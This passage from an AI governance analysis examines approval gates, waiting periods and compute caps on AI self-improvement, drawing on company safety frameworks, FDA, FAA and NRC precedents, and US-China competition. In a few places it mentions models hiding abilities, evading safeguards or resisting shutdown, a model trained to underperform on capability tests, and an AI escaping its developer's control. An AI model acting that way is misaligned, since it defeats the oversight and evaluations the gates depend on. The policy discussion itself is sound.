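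On paper, this is the closest any of the three companies has come to a capability freeze. But the threshold is very high, and even a company four times as fast as in 2024 would not meet the speed test. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that OpenAI used outside evaluators for biology and cyberattacks in its GPT-5.5 safety report but not for self-improvement. The framework also never defined the safeguards needed at Critical, so OpenAI could end a halt by writing a standard it already met.

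The same revision relaxed the rules on release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium risk grades, but began researching whether models could hide their abilities, evade safeguards or resist being shut down. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company made the changes because it expected systems able to cause severe harm soon and would need reliable safeguards.

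OpenAI has not always interpreted its thresholds in its own favour. It had rated earlier models High for cyber capabilities, but later announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new one. In May 2026, it also published a second framework to show how it complies with laws in California and the European Union, and kept the original as the basis for its internal decisions (OpenAI, 2026).

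Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. One threshold was a model that could significantly accelerate AI research at a leading company, and a higher one was a model that could cheaply automate the whole research process. In February 2025, the company recommended a security level for each threshold, with the strictest for full automation. It added that whether it adopted these measures might depend on whether other companies did, because one company's precautions do little if the rest ignore them.

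The September 2025 version of DeepMind's framework defined substantial acceleration more precisely, giving twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example. DeepMind also extended its safety reviews from public releases to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities, reasoning that internal use can be dangerous too. This made the rules stricter at the stage of development where an approval requirement for self-improvement has to apply. But DeepMind reviews its own evidence, and the framework sets no minimum time for the review.

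By early 2026, all three companies had written a competitor's behaviour into their rules as a possible reason to do less.

### Drug review with a deadline

Since 1962, US law has required drug manufacturers to prove that a new drug works, not just that it is safe. By the 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review an application. Manufacturers complained, as did patients, especially those with AIDS. In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which manufacturers pay for additional reviewers and the FDA aims to meet deadlines. The deadlines were initially 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority one, and the standard deadline later fell to ten.

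The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Congress achieved this largely by paying for more staff to review applications, and drugs still needed approval. Most of the requirement to prove that a drug worked also stayed in place. The law requires the FDA to decide by the deadline, but reviewers can still turn an application down or ask for more evidence.

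Deadlines also affected the timing of FDA decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn showed that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that a manufacturer later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those months as for others. Very few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

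FDA staff replied that they could not reproduce the result with the agency's own records, and identified errors in the data. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the errors but defended their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and different co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Hurried reviews may not explain all of these problems, because difficult applications take longer and a late approval can also be a sign of a risky drug.

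Even if deadlines caused some bad approvals, faster review may have been worth it. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under the act had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The act is a discouraging example for anyone who wants an approval requirement to slow development, since everyone involved treated the delay as a problem to fix.

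### Aircraft certification by the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so for decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' own employees to check designs on its behalf. From 2009, large manufacturers ran units of these employees, which meant Boeing chose and managed many of the people who certified its aircraft.

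The FAA delegated more of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing as the project went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing was initially responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans, and by late 2016 it was responsible for 79 of 91. Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had already launched a competing aircraft with more efficient engines.

The 737 MAX had new software that could automatically push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA engineers did not know this. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020, a House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to the software in a simulator in 2012, a delay that would have been catastrophic in flight. Four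 of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

The committee also published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The law continued to require that aircraft be certified, but more and more of the checking passed to people whose employer would lose money from any delay. An approval rule for AI could weaken similarly if a company's own staff, or its own models, did the approving. The company trains its AI reviewers and decides how strict they should be, so it can influence their decisions even though they don't fear for their jobs.

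After the crashes, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and stopped letting Boeing give each new plane its final safety sign-off. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf and made it illegal for manufacturers to pressure those people. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing sign off some of its aircraft again, every other week.

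### Reactor licensing that stayed slow

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorised no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012, but it was not the only cause of the gap. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and utilities stopped applying for almost 30 years after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Construction costs also rose for reasons other than safety rules. A 2020 study by Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision.

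When applications resumed, review was still slow. The NRC took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, although it had already approved an earlier version of their design. The reactors began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Construction problems, not the licensing review, caused most of that overrun.

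The experience of NuScale, which designs small reactors, better shows the burden of approval itself. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application. The NRC accepted it in 2017 and completed the certification in January 2023. By then, the company wanted to build a more powerful version, which needed another approval. An AI company that improves its models every few months would run into this problem much sooner.

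Reactor approvals stayed slow because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had little incentive to speed them up. Congress requires the NRC to recover most of its budget through fees, and the agency bills applicants by the hour, at about $300 in recent years, so a longer review raised the applicant's bill at no cost to the agency. The public would also blame the NRC for an accident but hardly notice a reactor that was never built, even if a coal plant that harmed people's health ran in its place.

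The NRC's approval process had stayed slow for nearly 50 years, but it came under pressure when technology companies and politicians began to want nuclear power for data centres. A 2024 law directed the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners.

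### Conditions under which a gate lasts

| Gate | Who bore the cost of delay | Who approved | Time limit on the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause commitment | The company | The company | None | Anthropic replaced it before it stopped any training over automated research |
| Drug review | Manufacturers and patients | A public agency | Yes, from 1992 | Most of the standard remained, but review took about half as long |
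| Aircraft certification | The manufacturer | Mostly the manufacturer's staff | No legal limit, but strong commercial pressure | Checks weakened until two crashes, then tightened |
| Reactor licensing | Applicants and electricity users | A public agency | No firm limit until 2025 | Review stayed slow for decades |

Delay hurt the applicant in every case, so that alone does not explain why some approval rules were loosened. Whether applicants could influence the approver mattered more. Drug manufacturers had patients on their side, while reactor builders had few allies until recently. Anthropic needed to persuade only its own leadership and board, so by this measure, an approval rule that an AI company imposes on itself is the weakest kind.

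The FDA's independence did more to protect its standards of evidence than to preserve long reviews. The agency kept most of its demands for evidence even after manufacturers started paying for its reviewers, but a deadline made long reviews a failure for the agency as well as for the applicant. This may be a good tradeoff when an approval rule is meant to catch errors, but when the rule is meant to slow development, a maximum review time limits how much it can do so.

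All these gates depended on someone's judgement, whereas a waiting period sets a minimum time, so mergers are a closer comparison. Since 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States have usually had to notify the government and then wait 30 days. That basic period has not changed since, although companies would often prefer to finish sooner.

The merger rule loosened in other ways. Officials can end a wait early if they see no problem, and for many years they often did. In 2000, Congress raised the minimum size of covered deals from $15 million to $50 million. Notifications fell from nearly 5,000 in fiscal year 2000 to about 1,200 two years later, though the market for mergers had also weakened. If a 60-day wait for AI models follows this pattern, its length could stay the same while fewer and fewer models count as having "significantly greater capabilities."

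A fixed waiting period is probably easier to defend than a judgement, because any change to it is obvious. Anthropic changed the meaning of its research threshold twice in 2026 and largely presented the changes as clarifications. It would be much harder to call a cut from 60 days to 30 a clarification. But the merger wait is a small part of a process that often takes months, so it was seldom the slowest step, which makes it weaker evidence about a wait that holds up everything else.

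These cases are also a small and uneven sample. All the public systems are American, and they are well known partly because something went wrong. The AI companies' frameworks go back only to September 2023, and none has yet been tested by a long halt in research.

More importantly, none of the older industries made a product that sped up its own development. A new drug does not help its manufacturer discover the next one faster, so a month's delay held back about as much progress in one decade as in the next. With AI, the same delay can hold back more progress with each generation. Pressure on approval rules could therefore build much faster than the decades it took at the FDA and the NRC. Anthropic has already revised its rules faster, issuing five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

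## Whether a gate in one company or country slows the field

An approval requirement slows only the companies it covers, but a dangerous capability arrives as soon as any developer reaches it. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and adopts a rule that delays its work by five months. A competitor without the rule then reaches the capability first, three months later than the leader would have. If only the second-place company adopts the rule, the capability arrives on the original date.

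This arithmetic assumes that developers don't affect each other. In practice they copy each other's methods and sometimes each other's safety practices, so a gate can delay the field by more or less than this.

| Who adopts the gate | Who gains ground | Longest likely delay before any developer has dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its closest competitors | Its lead over the next company, usually a few months at most |
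| All US companies | Chinese companies | About a year, by the AI Futures Project's estimate |
| US and Chinese companies | Anyone outside the agreement or secretly breaking it | Years, perhaps decades |

### One company alone

Amodei's first essay on pacing lists three steps: each company admits outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. In September, Anthropic committed on its own to only the first step. The 14-day wait it announced in November slightly limits its rate of progress, but no competitor has agreed to match it.

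In Gould and Bostock's simulation, that wait delays superintelligence at one company by 37 days. If Anthropic were leading by 20 days, the wait would put a competitor in the lead and delay the world's first superintelligence by only 20 days.

A company acting alone could achieve more if others imitated it. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. A waiting period is harder to spread this way than a new safety test, because a competitor that copies it gives up some speed. The competitor clauses in all three leading companies' safety frameworks suggest that they would be reluctant to do so.

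### All US companies

A rule covering every US company would remove most of the advantage one could gain over the others by refusing to slow down. It would also deal with a legal problem Amodei notes, that companies cannot easily coordinate on pace without government support. The main remaining concern would be China.

Vice President Vance, quoted in the law and national security publication Lawfare, fears that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that, for military AI, moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, attacked Amodei's September proposals on similar grounds.

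josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, uses game theory to explain why slowing down alone fails. Both countries might prefer a shared slowdown to a race. But if each gains an advantage by racing whatever the other does, both will race. This reasoning assumes that the winner controls what it builds. If racing mainly makes it more likely that nobody controls the result, finishing first is worth much less.

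In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the lead over Chinese companies at about four to eight months. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A delay that long could use up most of the lead if Chinese companies kept their present pace. Larsen and Dean expect their research compute cap to cause a one-year delay, which would use up all of it.

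### Would China slow down too?

If US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down too. Lifland and colleagues argue that much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in the United States and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A US slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. The group therefore estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped completely, which is longer than the present gap.

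tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, say the debate over slowing down should focus on how far behind China would be if the United States slowed. Supporters and critics often argue instead about how many months behind it is now. tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese companies could achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of US models in their research. A gate would reduce the second kind of progress but barely affect the first. The estimate of a year is a judgement about how much each kind contributes.

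A waiting period does less to slow copying than a general slowdown would. Under Amodei's proposal, a US company may sell its new model during the wait but may not use it for its own capabilities research. In those 60 to 90 days, Chinese companies could distil the model or use it for research that its developer may not yet use it for. Patel's rule would guarantee Chinese companies at least 90 days to do this. Subsequent models would still reach them later, because the developer would be building those models with older AI. But a rule meant to protect the US lead would also have to restrict what foreign competitors can do with new models.

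The risk of theft also weakens the case for racing. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) describes how a cybersecurity startup broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. If a startup can do this, a national intelligence agency could probably steal an automated AI researcher, which would erase the US lead when it mattered most. Lifland and colleagues think that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could even leave the United States further ahead once AI becomes superhuman. A gate would only give companies time to improve security, and they would still have to do the work.

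China's strategy may also give the United States more room to slow down than talk of a race suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China accepts being one or two years behind in models and hopes to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. It adds that Chinese leaders don't really believe in recursive self-improvement. If so, China might not rush to build better models because the US slowed down, though its leaders could change their minds once AI visibly sped up its own development.

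Lifland and colleagues would want US companies to speed up again if China came close to overtaking the US. This exception makes the gate less dangerous to adopt but less likely to last, because a false alarm about Chinese progress would be enough to lift it.

### The argument from computing power

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis published by Forethought in October, gives the most detailed reply to the fear of losing the lead, and its argument depends on chips. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below full speed, for example under a cap on research compute, while companies continue to sell and use AI. The analysis assumes that pacing is good for safety and considers only whether it would endanger US national security.

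Parrack argues that the United States' real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which would take China years to match. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one. But US companies divide their country's share among themselves, and a leading one has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips and AI researchers bring diminishing returns, Parrack estimates that this advantage would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both companies had equally good AI.

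These figures can show how strict a cap the United States could adopt without falling behind. Suppose the Chinese company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, as the company in Larsen and Dean's example does. The US company could match it by using about 18% of its own. If it used 37%, it would have twice as much research compute as the Chinese company, and its research would be about 1.4 times as fast. On these assumptions, the United States could adopt a substantial cap, but the 15% that Larsen and Dean suggest would make the US company's research slightly slower than its Chinese counterpart's.

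Computing power also runs AI workers. Even if US and Chinese models were equally good, Parrack expects the United States to be able to run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces, including several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses as China. If four US companies each used that amount for research, the ratio would be 14 to one.

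Parrack also doubts that racing is much faster than a steadier pace. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks, but it is unclear how many, because a company that moves more slowly can still make mistakes.

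Parrack considers three ways the argument from computing power could fail:

- **China could pool its chips** in one project while US companies keep competing. The nine-to-one ratio provides some protection here, since any company with more than a ninth of US computing power would still have more than all of China. A company with a quarter of it would have 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project, and by Parrack's estimate of returns, its research would be about 1.5 times as fast.
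- **Export controls could fail**, letting China buy the chips it lacks. This matters little for a slowdown of a few months, because new data centres take time to build. It matters a lot for a slowdown of several years.
- **The United States could misjudge its lead** and let China pull ahead. The 1.9-fold advantage applies only if both sides' AI is equally good at research. If China's AI made its research more than 1.9 times as productive, more chips would no longer be enough for a US company to catch up.

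The last objection is the most serious. If AI speeds up research only moderately, being a few months behind matters little, and the country with more chips can catch up. But in a steep software intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could mean much greater research ability. The argument from computing power is therefore weakest in the scenario that a gate is meant to prevent.

### An agreement that includes China

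Lifland and colleagues think a US slowdown could gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Neither country would fall behind the other by complying with an agreement, so the delay would no longer depend on the size of the US lead.

The terms of a US-China agreement would favour one side or the other. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Equal waiting periods would keep China roughly as far behind as it is now. An equal percentage cap on research compute would preserve the US advantage in chips. A shared ceiling on capability would let China catch up while US companies waited, so it would be the easiest of the three for China to accept and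 the hardest for the United States.

Anthropic thinks engaging China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States first defends its advantage in computing power. Amodei also wants to pursue coordination while keeping export controls. These aims could conflict, because export controls would help lock in the ranking that Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI, but they have not agreed to slow its development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that after President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange planned for November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement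 on AI. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

Neither government mentioned AI research done by AI when describing the dialogue and the channel. A negotiator could argue that Xi's remark about human control rules out fully autonomous self-improvement, but the remark does not commit either country to an approval step, a waiting period or an inspection.

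The incident channel might help after an AI escapes its developer's control, but it would not slow the research that led to the escape. A report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the new dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance.

### Deciding which models trigger the gate

An inspector first has to know whether a new model is capable enough for the rule to apply. Training computation is easy to define, but it becomes a worse guide to capability as algorithms improve, because equally capable models can then be trained with less of it. A new model could therefore stay under a fixed limit and still be more capable than the models legislators had in mind.

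Lifland and colleagues would measure capability directly, using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They would include some private tests, which are harder to game, and might focus on the ability to automate AI research. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models. A company might train a model to do badly on these tests, but the group thinks inspectors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on research tasks and having AI auditors search the company's work for signs of deception.

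Measurements made in good faith can also differ. METR's analyses of Anthropic's scores, for example, gave widely different estimates of the acceleration. If a small rise in a score could keep a model out of research for two months, companies would dispute the method every time.

### Separating safety research from capabilities research

Most proposed gates exempt safety work, because slowing it would defeat much of their purpose. But safety work can also make models more capable. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better AI researcher. A company that wanted to avoid the gate would have an incentive to describe its work as safety research.

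This is one reason why Lifland and colleagues want companies to publish their safety research. If a company used the computing power reserved for safety on capabilities research instead, it would pay for the work and then have to give its competitors the results. Auditors would then mostly check whether the company had published its work, which is easier than judging the work's purpose. They would reserve about 5% of computing power at first, low enough to be harmless even if companies misused all of it, and raise the share to perhaps 25% once the system worked.

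If companies had to publish their safety research, they might keep their best code out of the experiments for fear of revealing it, which would make the results less useful for their real models. Lifland and colleagues would let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, and appeal to auditors for further exceptions. For their estimates, they assume that the published safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's computing power would, on top of the 5% they leave for capabilities research. Chinese companies could read the publications too, which is one reason the group would not require US companies to publish all their AI research unless there were an international agreement.

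Under a waiting period, they would ideally let companies use a new model for testing, safety research and monitoring straight away. They would drop these exemptions if companies exploited them or the rules became too complicated. The gate would then also delay safety research, which companies would have to do with older models.

### Checking how companies use their chips

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every kind of gate depends on knowing how a company uses its computing power. Companies would regularly report how much they use for capabilities research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. In Larsen and Dean's example of such a report, a company uses 64% for capabilities research, 19% for customers, 4% for filters against misuse and 4% for other research, and 7% is idle.

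The auditors must confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company has no other chips. Without the second check, a company could follow every rule on its declared chips and do the forbidden work elsewhere.

Lifland argues that a waiting period needs no less checking than a compute cap, even though it restricts only one model. Auditors would have to make sure that the new model was not running anywhere inside the company for a forbidden purpose, that its work for outside customers was not coming back as research, and that the company was not using another company's new model instead. These checks require accounting for every chip. The waiting period is easy to state and its length is easy to check, but the ban on use during the wait is about as hard to enforce as a cap.

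Companies already have some of the necessary records. According to CSET, many large companies track computing use by project, though they lack common accounting standards for comparing it. *Governing Through the Cloud* finds that cloud providers already hold information that can show whether a customer is training a large model or running one. Distinguishing capabilities research from safety research this way would be harder, because both can involve the same kinds of computation.

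Lifland and colleagues think that within the United States, government-backed auditors working inside the companies should be enough. An agreement with China would have to withstand cheating by a government that controls its own buildings and suppliers. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), it is possible now or in the near future to verify how much computing power a developer has and how it divides that power. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes monitoring the data that moves through a data centre's network, so that neither government has to trust the other's chips. Such systems cannot inspect a secret data centre. Lifland and colleagues think that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily to reassure the other.

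### When stored-up improvements arrive at once

A gate can hold back new models without slowing the research that improves them. The improvements then accumulate, so the next model makes a larger jump when the gate opens. Lifland calls this a software overhang and considers it a strong reason to slow software progress itself.

Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. At that pace, if research continued at full speed during a nine-month ban on training runs, the first model trained afterwards would benefit from a fourfold gain all at once. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would accumulate a gain of about 24%.

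| Gate | What accumulates | What can happen when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to training, or a ceiling on new models | Better algorithms and training data | The next model is a much bigger jump |
| Capability freeze | Stronger models that may not do research | The company switches its research to the strongest one |
| Waiting period | Models that have not finished their wait | A modest step each time, or a larger one if a government suspends the rule |
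| Per-change approval | Changes in the review queue | Many changes take effect together if the company drops the rule |
| Research compute cap | Chips doing other work | The company moves them back to research |

A waiting period stores up less progress than a delay to training, because the company still uses its new algorithms in the next training run. It holds back only the newest models' research ability, and only for the length of the wait. But 60 days of progress could be a lot late in an explosion, and a rule that held models back for nine months would store up much more.

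A compute cap slows the research itself, so fewer improvements accumulate, but it leaves spare chips that a company can quickly redirect. If a company limited to using 15% of its compute for research wanted to use 64%, ending the cap would more than quadruple its research compute. Lifland and colleagues call this spare capacity "dry tinder" and worry about it most in a long international agreement, where years of new chips could become available the day the agreement collapsed. Their answer in *AI 2040*, a scenario for such an agreement, is "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. Raising the cap in stages would reduce the risk if the rule ended as planned, but not if one side suddenly withdrew.

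Stockpiling improvements also makes theft more rewarding. If a Chinese company stole nine months of US algorithms during a ban on US training runs, it could train a model with them immediately, while the companies that discovered them were still waiting for permission.
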